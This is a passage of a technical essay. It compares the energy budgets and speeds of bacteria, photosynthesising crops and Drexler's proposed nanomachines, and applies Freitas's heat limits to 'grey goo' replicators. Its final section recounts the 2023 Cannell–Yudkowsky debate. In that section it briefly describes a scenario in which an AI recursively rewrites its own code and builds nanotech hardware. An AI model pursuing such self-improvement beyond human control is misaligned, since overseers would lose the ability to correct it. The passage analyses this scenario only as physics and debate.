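Spread over 20 minutes, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, close to the typical figure that Solé and colleagues give. Dividing by the dry mass of 0.3 picograms gives about 4 kilowatts per kilogram. A live cell is roughly 70% water, so living bacteria release a little over 1 kilowatt per kilogram. This shows how quickly these cells use energy, but it is heat, so it isn't directly comparable with the 250 watts of work per kilogram from the lorry's engine.

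Rough estimates suggest that a single cell's surroundings would allow it to divide much faster. A sphere 2 micrometres across that gives off 1.3 × 10⁻¹² watts is less than a millionth of a degree warmer than the water around it. If it divided a thousand times faster with the same heat per copy, it would be only about 0.0002 °C warmer. England's inputs imply that *E. coli* uses about 1.3 million oxygen molecules a second, and diffusion in well-aerated water could bring roughly 2,000 times as many to a lone cell of that size. Getting enough food through the membrane and processing it would be much harder.

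Heat is a bigger problem for crowded cells. A litre of broth containing 10 grams of bacteria by dry mass gives off about 42 watts, and at a thousand times the growth rate it would heat up by about 10 °C a second. But oxygen would become scarce long before growth became that fast. Even at the normal rate, the cells would use up all the oxygen dissolved in the litre in about three seconds, so their growth would depend on how fast someone could bubble in more air.

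## Photosynthesis and the output of a sunlit surface

Crowded bacteria run short of oxygen because it enters their broth at a limited rate. Plants are similarly limited by sunlight, because they can't increase the rate at which it reaches each square metre of ground. Photosynthesis turns this light into sugar. Its first step is almost perfectly efficient, but crops typically store no more than about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that falls on a field in a year.

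### What happens to one photon

A leaf absorbs light with chlorophyll and other pigments. Several hundred pigment molecules form an antenna, which passes the energy of each absorbed photon (a particle of light) to a reaction centre. There, an energised chlorophyll molecule gives up an electron to a neighbouring molecule. This step, called charge separation, converts the light's energy into chemical energy.

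The energised chlorophyll could also lose its energy as heat or as a faint glow. The share of photons that separate charge depends on how fast each process runs:

share = separation rate / (separation rate + loss rate)

Charge separation in a reaction centre takes a few trillionths of a second, while the energised state would otherwise last a few billionths. If separation is a thousand times faster than loss, 99.9% of energised states lead to charge separation. The time energy spends in the antenna before it reaches the reaction centre lowers this share somewhat.

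Quantum efficiency is the share of absorbed photons that lead to stable products. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) puts it at nearly 100% in the best conditions. In theory, a plant needs at least eight photons to release one molecule of oxygen, and laboratory measurements give nine or ten.

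Quantum efficiency measures the fraction of absorbed photons that move an electron, regardless of how much of their energy is kept. A blue photon can carry 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll turns the surplus into heat almost at once, so each moves one electron. A photon is also counted as used even if most of its energy becomes heat in later steps.

### From sunlight to sugar

*Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) calculates the smallest possible energy losses in a leaf at 30 °C for C3 plants, such as wheat, rice and soybean, and for C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane. C4 plants use extra energy to concentrate carbon dioxide inside the leaf.

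| Loss | Sunlight's energy left, C3 | Sunlight's energy left, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths the plant can't use | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light that the leaf reflects or lets through | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Surplus energy of the bluer photons | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Turning photon energy into sugar | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

The fourth row shows the largest loss after the unusable wavelengths. A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar. Eight moles of red photons carry about 1,400 kilojoules, and the sugar made from one mole of carbon dioxide stores 477 kilojoules. Thermodynamics limits how much of a photon's energy is available for work, and the plant uses up some of that available energy moving electrons and making sugar.

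Photorespiration begins when Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar, attaches oxygen instead. The plant then uses energy to recycle the product and releases carbon dioxide it had already captured. The amount of carbon lost depends on the plant, the temperature and the carbon dioxide level. *Boosting photosynthesis opens new opportunities for agriculture sustainability and circular economy*, a 2025 paper on barley, puts the loss at 20–50% of the captured carbon.

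C4 plants largely avoid this loss because their high internal concentration of carbon dioxide keeps oxygen from reacting. They need at least 12 photons per molecule of carbon dioxide, compared with at least 8 for C3 plants, but can still store more of the sunlight. Here, using more energy for one operation increases the output of the whole system.

Plants also burn some of their sugar to grow and repair themselves, a process called respiration. The assumed loss in the table is 30% of the sugar, the low end of the 30–60% range for major crops.

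Efficiencies in real fields are lower than those in the table. Blankenship and colleagues give peak efficiencies of 3.5% for C3 plants and 4.3% for C4 plants during rapid growth. Over a year, efficiency falls to 1% or less, partly because most crops collect light only during a growing season.

### What bright light does to a leaf

The losses in the table apply in dim light. In bright light, the later reactions can't use photons as fast as the leaf absorbs them, and the share that the leaf uses falls sharply. The example below applies Zhu and colleagues' percentages to a leaf that absorbs 1,000 photons in a short time in full sun.

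| Light | Photons absorbed | Share used | Photons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of full sun | 100 | about 80% | 80 |
| Half of full sun | 500 | as little as 25% | 125 |
| Full sun | 1,000 | under 10% | under 100 |

These percentages are approximate, so the small differences in the last column don't mean much. The leaf makes sugar at roughly the same rate in all three rows, although its efficiency varies eightfold. It turns the unused energy into heat because the excess could otherwise damage it. Blankenship and colleagues give a similar loss for leaves in full sun, up to 80% of the absorbed energy.

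Rubisco is one of the main bottlenecks. It is so slow that plants must make large amounts of it, and versions that react less with oxygen tend to be even slower. When Zhu and colleagues were writing, researchers who swapped amino acids in its main part had produced only worse enzymes. This looks like a real obstacle, and it may mean that Rubisco is close to the best possible trade-off between speed and selectivity.

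But Rubisco's position on that frontier also affects how much carbon a crop captures. Zhu and colleagues calculated that the Rubisco in C3 crops suits air with about 220 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the average over the past 400,000 years. The same amount of enzyme could capture 10% more carbon if its balance of speed and selectivity suited the modern atmosphere. They also cite a prediction that Rubisco from a red alga would raise a crop's daily carbon gain by 27%.

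The rest of the leaf's machinery seems to have room for improvement too. In a computer model, Zhu and colleagues used simulated evolution to redistribute a fixed amount of nitrogen among a leaf's photosynthetic enzymes, and the rate of photosynthesis in bright light rose by 60%. This is only a model, but experimenters had already made tobacco grow more by giving it more of one enzyme that the model found to be in short supply.

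Natural selection may favour wasting some light, because a leaf that absorbs more than it can use also shades its competitors. A fast-growing microbe gains in a similar way by using up sugar that others could have used more efficiently. In a field of identical crops, however, the top leaves waste light while the lower leaves have too little. Enzymes limit the top leaves and energy limits the lower ones, even when they are on the same plant. Breeders could reduce this waste by giving crops less chlorophyll or steeper leaves, so that more light reaches the lower leaves.

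### Comparing a field with a solar panel

A Macmillan biology textbook says that the electron-moving stage of photosynthesis captures up to 24% of sunlight, about as much as good solar cells, but that the whole process captures at most about 4%. A fair comparison also has to account for the plant storing energy, while a solar panel only delivers electricity.

Blankenship and colleagues solved this by supposing that a panel's electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. This stores 1.23 electronvolts of free energy per electron, almost the same as the 1.24 that photosynthesis stores when it makes sugar. They multiplied three efficiencies to get a total of about 14%: 18% for a typical commercial silicon panel, 95% to correct for the sun's changing angle over a year, and 80% for the equipment that splits the water. The total drops to 10 or 11% if the panels' voltage doesn't match the equipment's.

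Crops, at 1% or less over a year, are therefore at least ten times less efficient. Microscopic algae in tanks reach about 3% over a year and perhaps 5–7% for short periods. The panel figures date from 2011. Many panels on sale today convert more than 20% of sunlight, which would raise the 14% figure to at least 15%.

This comparison favours the panel in one respect, because it leaves out the energy used to manufacture the panel. A plant builds and repairs itself with the energy it captures, and any self-copying machine that ran on sunlight would have to do the same. The 30% lost to respiration in the calculation by Zhu and colleagues includes part of the energy used for this building and repair, but it is far too small to explain a tenfold difference.

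Some of the gap comes from the way photosynthesis evolved. It moves electrons in two light-driven stages that absorb nearly the same wavelengths. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this overlap nearly halves energy efficiency compared with stages that use different parts of the spectrum. They propose replacing one stage with a version based on bacterial pigments that absorb infrared light plants can't use. Nobody has yet built such a plant, but it wouldn't violate the laws of thermodynamics.

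### Crops that engineers have changed

Recent field trials give some idea of what easier changes can achieve. In *Synthetic photorespiratory bypass more stably increases potato yield per plant*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2025) gave potatoes three enzymes that provide another way to process the product of Rubisco's reaction with oxygen. In normal conditions at several sites in China, yield per plant rose by 21–69% and photosynthesis by 10–18%. Lin and colleagues put the present efficiency of photosynthesis at 1–2%.

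The new route seems to use more energy than the natural one. According to *Shortcutting photorespiration*, a 2025 review, a plant normally uses five ATP and three NADPH (a molecule that carries high-energy electrons) each time Rubisco reacts with oxygen, while the potatoes' route uses eight ATP and five NADPH. But the new route releases carbon dioxide close to Rubisco, which makes further reactions with oxygen less likely.

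A leaf in bright light has energy to spare, so a route that uses more energy could still benefit the plant by relieving the shortage of carbon dioxide. The potatoes' yield rose most in the sunny north of China, which fits this explanation. It also rose 13–30% in bad weather, including long spells of dim light and rain, which fits it less well. Lin and colleagues measured yield per plant, so the gain per hectare also depends on how closely farmers can plant the new potatoes.

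The same group had less success with rice. Plants with this bypass or a similar one yielded 7–27% more grain in spring but 13–16% less in autumn because fewer of their seeds developed. Heat may make such bypasses more useful. *Photosynthetic Responses to Rising CO2 and Temperature*, a 2026 review, finds that synthetic bypasses have the strongest field evidence for improved performance at high temperatures.

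Another approach is to help leaves recover faster after bright light. When a leaf becomes shaded by a cloud or another leaf, it keeps turning light into heat for several minutes, although it could now use that light. In one model, this delay reduces the carbon soybeans could capture in a day by 11%. Singh, De Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Combined Effects of Elevated [CO2] and Accelerated NPQ Relaxation*, tested soybeans with three added genes that speed up this recovery. The plants used light more efficiently early in the season, but they captured no more carbon, grew no more overall and produced no more seed, even with extra carbon dioxide in the air.

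That trial covered only the 2021 season. In earlier trials, soybeans with the same genes produced 24.5% more seed in one of two years. Tobacco with these genes grew larger, but similar changes made some other species grow less. Making one step more efficient doesn't guarantee a larger harvest.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Technology Networks' *This Odd Little Plant Could Help Turbocharge Crop Yields* reported in March 2026 that researchers had used a protein from hornworts, a group of small land plants, to pack Rubisco into dense clusters in a laboratory plant. They still need a way to supply the clusters with concentrated carbon dioxide.

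### When sunlight limits a replicator

In full sun, then, enzymes limit a top leaf more than the supply of energy does. But energy does limit growth under some conditions, which a simple calculation identifies.

Imagine a film of self-copying machines that covers the ground and runs on sunlight. Let h be its thickness, ρ its density, and e the energy stored in each kilogram of it. Each square metre of the film then contains hρe joules. If sunlight delivers S watts per square metre and the machines store a share η of it in new machines, the film needs this long to capture the energy for a second film:

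time = hρe/(ηS)

Suppose S averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, e is 20 megajoules per kilogram, and the film is as dense as water.

| Thickness | Time at 20% efficiency | Time at 1% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 8 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 0.2 millimetres (about the thickness of a leaf) | 28 hours | 23 days |
| 1 millimetre | 6 days | 116 days |

The machines also need time to assemble their copies, however much energy they have. Suppose assembly takes 20 minutes, about as long as *E. coli* takes to divide in rich broth. At 20% efficiency, a film 2.4 micrometres thick takes exactly that long to capture the energy it needs to copy itself. In a thinner film, assembly time limits growth, so faster machinery would speed up growth and better efficiency would not. In a thicker film, sunlight limits growth, and the reverse is true. Whether energy limits the machines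 therefore depends on the film's thickness as well as their design.

Crowding also makes growth linear. If the new machines stay on the same patch of ground, they add thickness but collect no extra light. A one-micrometre film at 20% efficiency would grow by another micrometre every 8 minutes and be about 8 times its original size after an hour. If the new machines could spread at once onto empty sunlit ground, growth would be exponential. The film would double about every 6 minutes and be about 1,300 times its original size after an hour. This assumes that assembly is fast enough to keep up.

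Several of the assumptions could change these times:

- **Sunlight:** Blankenship and colleagues give a yearly average of about 170 watts per square metre at the Earth's surface, but full sun delivers about 1,000. A film at midday could therefore grow five times as fast as the table says.
- **Energy content:** Zhu and colleagues use 17–23 megajoules per kilogram for dry soybean material. A living leaf that is 80% water contains only about 4 megajoules per kilogram, which makes the times five times shorter.
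- **Efficiency:** The 20% figure has to include every loss between the sunlight and the finished machine. It is well above the 12% or so that Blankenship and colleagues give as the theoretical limit for making sugar by photosynthesis. It also requires the film to absorb most of the light, which a one-micrometre layer of leaf tissue would not do.
- **Raw materials:** A film that stored 40 watts per square metre as sugar would use up the carbon dioxide in a one-metre layer of still air in a little over three minutes. Without wind or another source of carbon, it would run out of carbon long before it ran out of light.

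The formula can also be used to check claims about fast growth. *Green goo is plausible*, a 2023 forum post, describes a hypothetical engineered organism that covers the land with a photosynthetic mat, and suggests that it could double in less than 10 minutes by taking working parts from existing leaves. If the mat were as thick and as wet as a leaf and sunlight had to supply all the energy in the new tissue, the mat would have to store about 1,300 watts per square metre to double in 10 minutes. That is more than full sunlight delivers, so no improvement in the organism's machinery would make such growth possible.

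Reusing leaf parts partly avoids this limit, because earlier sunlight has already supplied the energy to make them. The mat would need energy only to collect, move and reassemble the parts, so it might double much faster than sunlight alone would allow. But it would have to return to the slower rate once it used up the leaves within reach.

The energy needed for each copy limits how fast a thick film in sunlight can grow, so the missing premise in the wider argument is close to true in this case. But another step of the argument then fails, because living things that grow on sunlight are far from the limit of energy efficiency. If a designed film stored 10% of the sunlight in new machines and a crop stored 1%, the film could produce ten times as much per square metre as the crop.

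## Proposed machines that would be faster than cells

Cells build with proteins, which are soft, work in water and often rely on random collisions to bring them the next molecule. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler asked what machines of a similar size could do if their parts were as stiff as diamond and moved molecules into place mechanically. He later described the idea to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) as arrays of nanoscale devices that guide the motion of reactive molecules. Nobody has built such a system, so its speeds and powers are design calculations, whereas the figures for the F1 motor and *E. coli* are measurements or estimates based on measurements.

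### Drexler's figures

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, reports several of these calculations in a paper on how fast self-copying machines could spread, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Drexler's assembly arm would contain about 4 million atoms and perform about a million operations a second. Open Philanthropy lists a similar rate among the book's claims. The arm's tip would need to move at only 1 centimetre a second to reach that rate, because it would travel 10 nanometres per operation.

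A ribosome, by comparison, adds at most about 20 amino acids a second. The enzyme carbonic anhydrase can convert about a million carbon dioxide molecules a second, but it repeats one simple reaction, whereas the arm would have to build varied structures.

Drexler calculated that a complete manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas thinks that a machine specialised for copying itself might need only two arms and a simple computer, with about 70 million atoms in total. The arms would place that many atoms in 35 seconds at one atom per operation. He puts the minimum copying time at about 100 seconds.

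*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives a power density of about 4 × 10¹⁴ watts per cubic metre and an efficiency above 99% for Drexler's electrostatic motor. A passage from Drexler's book in Foresight Institute's *More energy* puts the power density above 10¹⁵. The motor's small size accounts for much of this power density. With the same surface speed and the same force per square metre of surface, a motor a thousand times smaller in every direction delivers a thousand times as much power per cubic metre, because it has more surface for its volume.

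The last figure is the heat from the chemistry. Drexler estimated about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product if saving energy isn't a design priority. He thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory if nearly every step were reversible.

| Quantity | What it measures | Drexler's calculation | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly operations per second | Speed | about 1,000,000 (arm) | about 20 (ribosome) |
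| Time to make its own mass | Speed of the whole system | about 1,000 seconds | about 1,200 seconds (*E. coli*) |
| Power a motor delivers, in watts per cubic metre | Power density | 4 × 10¹⁴ to over 10¹⁵ | 2–6 × 10⁷ (F1, estimated peak) |
| Heat while copying, in kilowatts per kilogram | Power density | about 100 | about 4 (*E. coli*, dry mass) |
| Share of input that a motor turns into work | Energy efficiency | over 99% | nearly 100% (F1, at stall) |
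| Heat per kilogram of product, in megajoules | Energy efficiency | about 100, or 0.1 in theory | about 5 (*E. coli*, dry mass) |

The F1 power density is based on protein being 1.35 times as dense as water. The figure of 100 kilowatts per kilogram is Drexler's 100 megajoules divided by his 1,000 seconds.

On these figures, Drexler's motor is no more efficient than F1 but has roughly ten million times its power density. His manufacturing system would be less efficient than a bacterium, releasing about 20 times as much heat per kilogram. That comparison is loose, because the bacterium starts with ready-made nutrients and the two make quite different materials. Still, a designer could accept Cannell's claim about energy and propose a much faster machine. Freitas comes close to doing so. He doubts that early nanomachines will use energy much more efficiently than natural enzymes, which he says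 have evolved for efficiency over eons, yet he gives 100 seconds as a reasonable copying time.

The arm is about 50,000 times as fast as a ribosome, but the whole system takes 1,000 seconds to make its own mass, which is only slightly faster than *E. coli*. At one atom per operation, the arm could place as many atoms as it contains in four seconds. Most of the 1,000 seconds is presumably due to the other parts the system needs.

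### How drag links speed and heat

Two flat crystals can slide over each other with very little friction if their atoms don't line up. Physicists generally assume this friction is proportional to speed and contact area. *Kinetic Friction of Structurally Superlubric 2D Material Interfaces* (Wang, Ma and Tosatti, 2023) calculates it for a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon on graphite.

If the drag force is γv, where v is speed and γ is a constant for that machine, then an operation that moves a part a distance d loses γvd as heat. The machine performs v/d operations a second, so

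heat per operation = γvd

heating power = γv²

Running the machine twice as fast doubles the heat per operation and quadruples the heat per second. Freitas considers moving Drexler's arm at 1 metre per second instead of 1 centimetre per second, which might reduce the copying time to one second. According to the formulas, the arm would then produce 100 times as much friction heat per operation and 10,000 times as much per second. Freitas calls a one-second copying time "probably unachievable", partly because hot machines are less reliable.

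Slower machines can match the output of fast ones if there are more of them. The output of N machines running at speed v is proportional to Nv, and their friction heat is proportional to Nv². Ten times as many machines at a tenth of the speed therefore make the same amount of product with a tenth of the heat. Running slowly wouldn't reduce the heat for a given output if the friction force were the same at every speed, as it roughly is when someone drags a heavy box across a floor.

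Running a machine more slowly also doesn't reduce the heat that each operation releases at any speed. If an arm loses 10 kT per operation to friction at its normal speed and another 10 kT to chemistry, slowing it down reduces only the friction loss.

| Speed | Machines needed for the same output | Heat per operation | Total heat, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 0.1 times as many | 110 kT | 5.5 times |
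| Normal | the same | 20 kT | the same |
| A tenth of normal | 10 times as many | 11 kT | 0.55 times |
| A hundredth of normal | 100 times as many | 10.1 kT | 0.505 times |

Slowing the arms to a tenth of normal speed saves nearly half the heat, but slowing them by another factor of ten saves almost nothing. Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram comes from chemistry, so most of that heat would remain even with slower arms. For a product made of carbon, it amounts to nearly 500 kT per atom. Reaching the theoretical figure of 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, or about half a kT per atom, would require different chemistry.

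Making up for slower machines by using more of them also takes extra time if the machines have to make each other. Suppose a factory starts with one machine and needs the output of 1,000 fast ones. If a fast machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, the factory needs ten doublings, which take just under three hours. Machines that run at a tenth of the speed take 10,000 seconds to copy themselves, and the factory needs 10,000 of them. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 37 hours.

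A factory that makes ordinary goods can avoid most of this burden because it builds its machines once and uses them for years. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes how many small fabricators could work together to make products of human size. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas assumes a 10-kilogram factory that makes 1 kilogram of goods an hour. Such a factory could be useful and contain very fast parts, but it would need ten hours to make its own mass, about 30 times as long as *E. coli* takes.

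### Drag and random motion

These speeds depend on low drag, and some critics think Drexler underestimated the drag. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on energy losses, including those from sound waves made by moving parts and from the scattering of atomic vibrations. In online debates about the book, critics have argued that rods sliding against and striking each other would lose 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as his figures allow. They also point to nested carbon nanotubes, whose friction seems to be orders of magnitude higher than he calculated for bearings.

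If the critics are right and drag is 1,000 times higher, the arm would have to slow down by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, to keep its heating power the same. It would still perform about 30,000 operations a second, over 1,000 times as many as a ribosome. But if the whole manufacturing system slowed down equally, it would take nearly nine hours to make its own mass, much longer than a bacterium takes to replicate.

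The vibrating atoms that cause drag on a moving part also push it about at random, and the **fluctuation–dissipation theorem** relates the two effects. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) used this theorem to estimate drag in molecular bearings from the random motion in short computer simulations. The method makes it easier to compare designs, but it doesn't replace measuring a real bearing.

An assembly arm has to put molecules in the right place, and heat makes this harder by increasing random motion. According to Freitas, Drexler calculated that a 10-nanometre force sensor measuring 10 piconewtons would be wrong 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin (27 °C), 3% at 500 kelvin and 16% at 1,000 kelvin. A machine that runs too fast to stay cool would therefore make more mistakes.

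The most detailed argument about random motion concerns Drexler's mechanical computer, which represents bits by the positions of sliding rods. A critic estimated that a rod could shift by about 0.7 nanometres, enough to cause an error. A defender replied that the drive mechanism would hold the rod in place. The critic agreed that the estimate would be wrong if the mechanism worked as Drexler described, but thought Drexler's numbers were still too close to quantum limits to be realistic. The critic accepted that a larger and slower version would eventually work, but doubted it could compete with transistors.

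This objection is a reason to think Drexler's speeds are optimistic, but not that machines can't be faster than cells. The same critic wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if machines a hundred times as productive as biological systems were physically possible, at least for the kinds of products that biology makes.

### Why proteins suit water

Another objection, from the physicist Richard Jones, is that a stiff nanomachine in water would have to resist the molecules that constantly bombard every part of it and the tendency of its surfaces to stick together. Cells use both effects, because random motion brings molecules together and attraction between surfaces helps proteins fold and assemble. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones argues that softer designs and ones based on biology may have a greater impact much sooner.

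Drexler's designs avoid some of these problems by keeping water out, and *Nanosystems* includes sections on seals, pumps and vacuum systems. Critics doubt that a machine could keep its interior dry while constantly taking in raw materials. A commenter under Jones's post replied that *Nanosystems* also lays the groundwork for building solids other than diamond. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a forum discussion of Jones's critique, another commenter accuses him of attacking a straw man but concedes that Drexler's first ideas were a bit naive.

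Jones gives a good reason to expect that proteins will be hard to outperform in water. His argument is weaker for a machine with a dry interior, if anyone can make one. It is also about which designs work at all, and doesn't depend on how little energy they use.

### Cooling and supplies

As with bacteria, cooling is easy for one nanomachine and very hard for a solid block of them. Suppose Drexler's motor delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ watts per cubic metre and loses 1% of that as heat. For a ball of such motors in still water,

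temperature rise at the surface = heat per cubic metre × radius² / (3 × thermal conductivity of water)

A ball 100 nanometres across would be less than 0.01 °C warmer than the water around it, and one 4 micrometres across would be about 9 °C warmer. For a ball a millimetre across, the formula gives over 500,000 °C, so it would destroy itself long before reaching a steady temperature. The actual heating would be greater, because most of the motors' work would also end up as heat nearby.

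Right after giving the motor's power density, Drexler noted that limits on cooling would presumably prevent a cubic metre of these motors from running steadily at that level. His book also discusses branching channels that would carry coolant through a large machine.

Heat is also a problem for computers. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas considers a dense molecular processor that moves single electrons at 10 gigahertz, and finds that it would use about 10¹⁸ watts per cubic metre, which he calls untenable. Drexler's manufacturing system would use far less power for its size, but at 100 kilowatts per kilogram it would still heat up by more than 100 °C a second without cooling.

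When cooling limits a machine's output, energy efficiency determines how fast it can make things. If coolant can remove 10 kilowatts from a machine and each kilogram of product releases 100 megajoules of heat, the machine can make at most one kilogram every 10,000 seconds. Halving the heat per kilogram would double this maximum, but faster arms would not raise it.

The supply of raw materials can also limit how fast a machine copies itself. Freitas compared the elements in some of Drexler's designs with those in living things and the Earth's crust, and found that sulfur was the scarcest relative to what the machines need. He estimated that waiting for sulfur could make copying take up to 41 times as long. A machine that could otherwise copy itself in 100 seconds would then need over an hour, about three times as long as *E. coli* in a rich broth. Other designs might need less sulfur, but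 they would still need a supply of the elements they contain.

### When a whole planet has to lose the heat

Freitas's main calculation applies the heat limit to the entire Earth to estimate how quickly self-copying machines could turn the world's living matter into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "grey goo". A single machine that copied itself in 100 seconds could produce enough copies to do this in about two hours, if the copies could spread everywhere at once and never ran short of anything. But machines drifting on the wind from one place would need nearly a month to get around the world.

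Heat is a stricter limit. The Earth already has to radiate away about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that it absorbs from the sun, and it can lose additional heat only by getting warmer. Freitas's formula for the final doubling is

shortest time in seconds = heat released / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

where T is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin and the heat is in joules. Without any machines, his simplified Earth has a temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8 °C.

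| Average temperature of the Earth | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100 °C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas considers 100 megajoules per kilogram much more likely and concludes that machines warming the planet by only 4 °C would need about 20 months. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

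He also calculates when heat would start to limit growth. If the machines can copy themselves in 100 seconds and keep the Earth at 27 °C, they reach the limit when their total mass is about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Each later doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 or so take about seven months in total. Making the machines ten times faster would save less than two hours. Releasing a tenth of the heat per kilogram would cut the seven months to about three weeks.

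These times are rough estimates. Freitas multiplies the heat per kilogram of product by the mass of all living matter, although he estimates that living things contain enough carbon for machines with only 23% of that mass. The final doubling would make only half of those machines, and counting only the heat from making that half would shorten the 20 months to a little over two months. But he also assumes that the Earth radiates heat better than it does, and using a more realistic value lengthens the times by about 40%.

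The machines would release heat where they were consuming plants, and Freitas argues that most of it would stay there, even though the oceans could in principle absorb the heat from burning all living matter and warm by only about 0.01 °C.

The wider argument's missing premise, that energy per operation limits throughput, therefore holds in this case. But the limit depends on scale, because a few grams of the same machines, spread thinly enough to stay cool, would grow at a rate set by their speed and supplies.

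### Room to improve is not a blueprint

A large gap between what cells do and what physics allows is not evidence that engineers can build a machine that does better. If the drag of water were the only obstacle, kinesin could take millions of steps a second, but that doesn't show that any arrangement of atoms can walk that fast, or that anyone could make one that does.

In his appendix on method, Drexler separates how well a product would perform from whether anyone can manufacture it, and much of the dispute over his work has been about manufacture. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a molecular assembler would have "sticky fingers", because atoms would stick to the manipulator, and "fat fingers", because there wouldn't be room for enough manipulators to control a reaction. Drexler answered in the *Drexler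 Smalley Debate* that he had never proposed handling individual atoms, but rather positioning reactive molecules mechanically so that they would react through ordinary chemistry.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* points out that scientists have studied this kind of assembly under the name diamondoid mechanosynthesis. But calculating how fast a finished machine would run cannot settle either Smalley's objections or Drexler's reply.

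In 1999, Freitas reported that commercially available electrostatic motors about 200 micrometres across delivered between 10,000 and 100,000 watts per cubic metre. That is billions of times less than the figure Drexler calculated for his motor, and hundreds to thousands of times less than the estimated peak for F1.

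## The 2023 debate over whether cells rule out better nanomachines

Cannell made his claim about cells as part of a reply to Yudkowsky. In 2021, Yudkowsky had argued that engineers could in principle build an AI that computes far more efficiently than a brain, because "biology is simply not that efficient". *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes the passage at length.

As evidence, he compared ATP synthase with the brain. ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, he wrote, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. The brain is younger, and it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire quickly again. He estimated that the energy the brain uses for computing is about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum. The biological "software" for general intelligence is younger still, so he expected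 it to reach less than 1% of the theoretical maximum.

The inference from wasteful nerve cells to wasteful thinking depends on the idea that evolution perfects old and heavily used parts first. Energy per signal doesn't by itself determine the quality of a brain's software, since a good program can run on a wasteful chip. Cannell made a similar inference in the other direction, arguing that if the brain's hardware is efficient, its software probably is too, because the same evolutionary process produced both.

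### What Cannell claimed

Cannell was arguing against a scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code until it runs out of improvements, then uses nanotechnology to build much better hardware. Energy use could limit such an AI. In a comment, he supposed that matching one human brain takes ten graphics processors and 10 kilowatts, and that a superintelligence needs the computing power of ten billion brains. It would then need 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power humanity uses. If nanotechnology made computing a million times more efficient, it would need 100 megawatts, which one ordinary power station can supply.

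So he had good reason to ask whether nanotechnology could supply that factor of a million. In the post, he answers only in terms of energy and gives no limit on how fast nanomachines could work, although he calls efficiency the dominant constraint on replicators and on "nanorobots in general".

He widened the claim in a thread about the question in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* If biology were far from Pareto optimal, he wrote, engineers could make artificial cells that do everything natural ones do, orders of magnitude better. Most importantly, such strong nanotechnology "could replicate Much faster and using Much less energy". If biology is Pareto optimal, only "weak nanotech" is possible, which he considered another name for bioengineering. He compared this to chip manufacturing, where an old process isn't Pareto optimal because a newer one does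 nearly everything it does, only better.

These two options, strong nanotechnology in Cannell's sense and bioengineering, leave out machines that are much faster than a cell but use more energy per copy. A machine with Freitas's copying time of 100 seconds and Drexler's heat output would be 12 times as fast as *E. coli* and give off about 20 times as much heat per kilogram.

### Birds, jets and power stations

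A commenter called Vaniver made this point by comparing a bird with a jet. The bird may use fewer calories per mile, but the jet is better for speed or carrying passengers.

Engineers can also design for efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* scores flyers by weight times distance per unit of energy. Its examples include a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel and a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol, neither of which was fast. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues more generally that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient things even when a simple, inefficient design would serve people almost as well or better.

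Cannell answered Vaniver that electricity is cheap but not free, so it still becomes a constraint. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that $2,000 a year for each human-level AI was negligible. Cannell then said that energy was probably not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI but was on superintelligence, because the world's power supply couldn't run much more artificial neural computing than all human brains perform together.

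This reply is about how many jets the world can fuel, and it doesn't dispute that the jet is faster. A limit on fuel is a limit on total output, like Freitas's limit on the heat from a planet full of nanomachines.

Another commenter, habryka, asked why a superintelligence couldn't build a brain the size of a factory and use more power. Cannell estimated that a one-gigawatt power station could run about a million graphics processors, but that Nvidia was then making fewer than 100,000 high-end ones a year. With hardware as efficient as the brain, the same station could eventually run 100 million artificial minds at 10 watts each. habryka concluded that the bottleneck was the supply of chips and had nothing to do with energy.

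Cannell responded that energy efficiency and speed are hard to separate. Making circuits smaller has reduced both their cost and their energy use, and as that process ends, power becomes a larger share of the cost of computing. This is a good argument about chips, where shrinking circuits improved several measures at once. It is weaker for molecular machines. A mutation can slow F1, for example, without changing the fuel it uses.

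### What designers want from a machine

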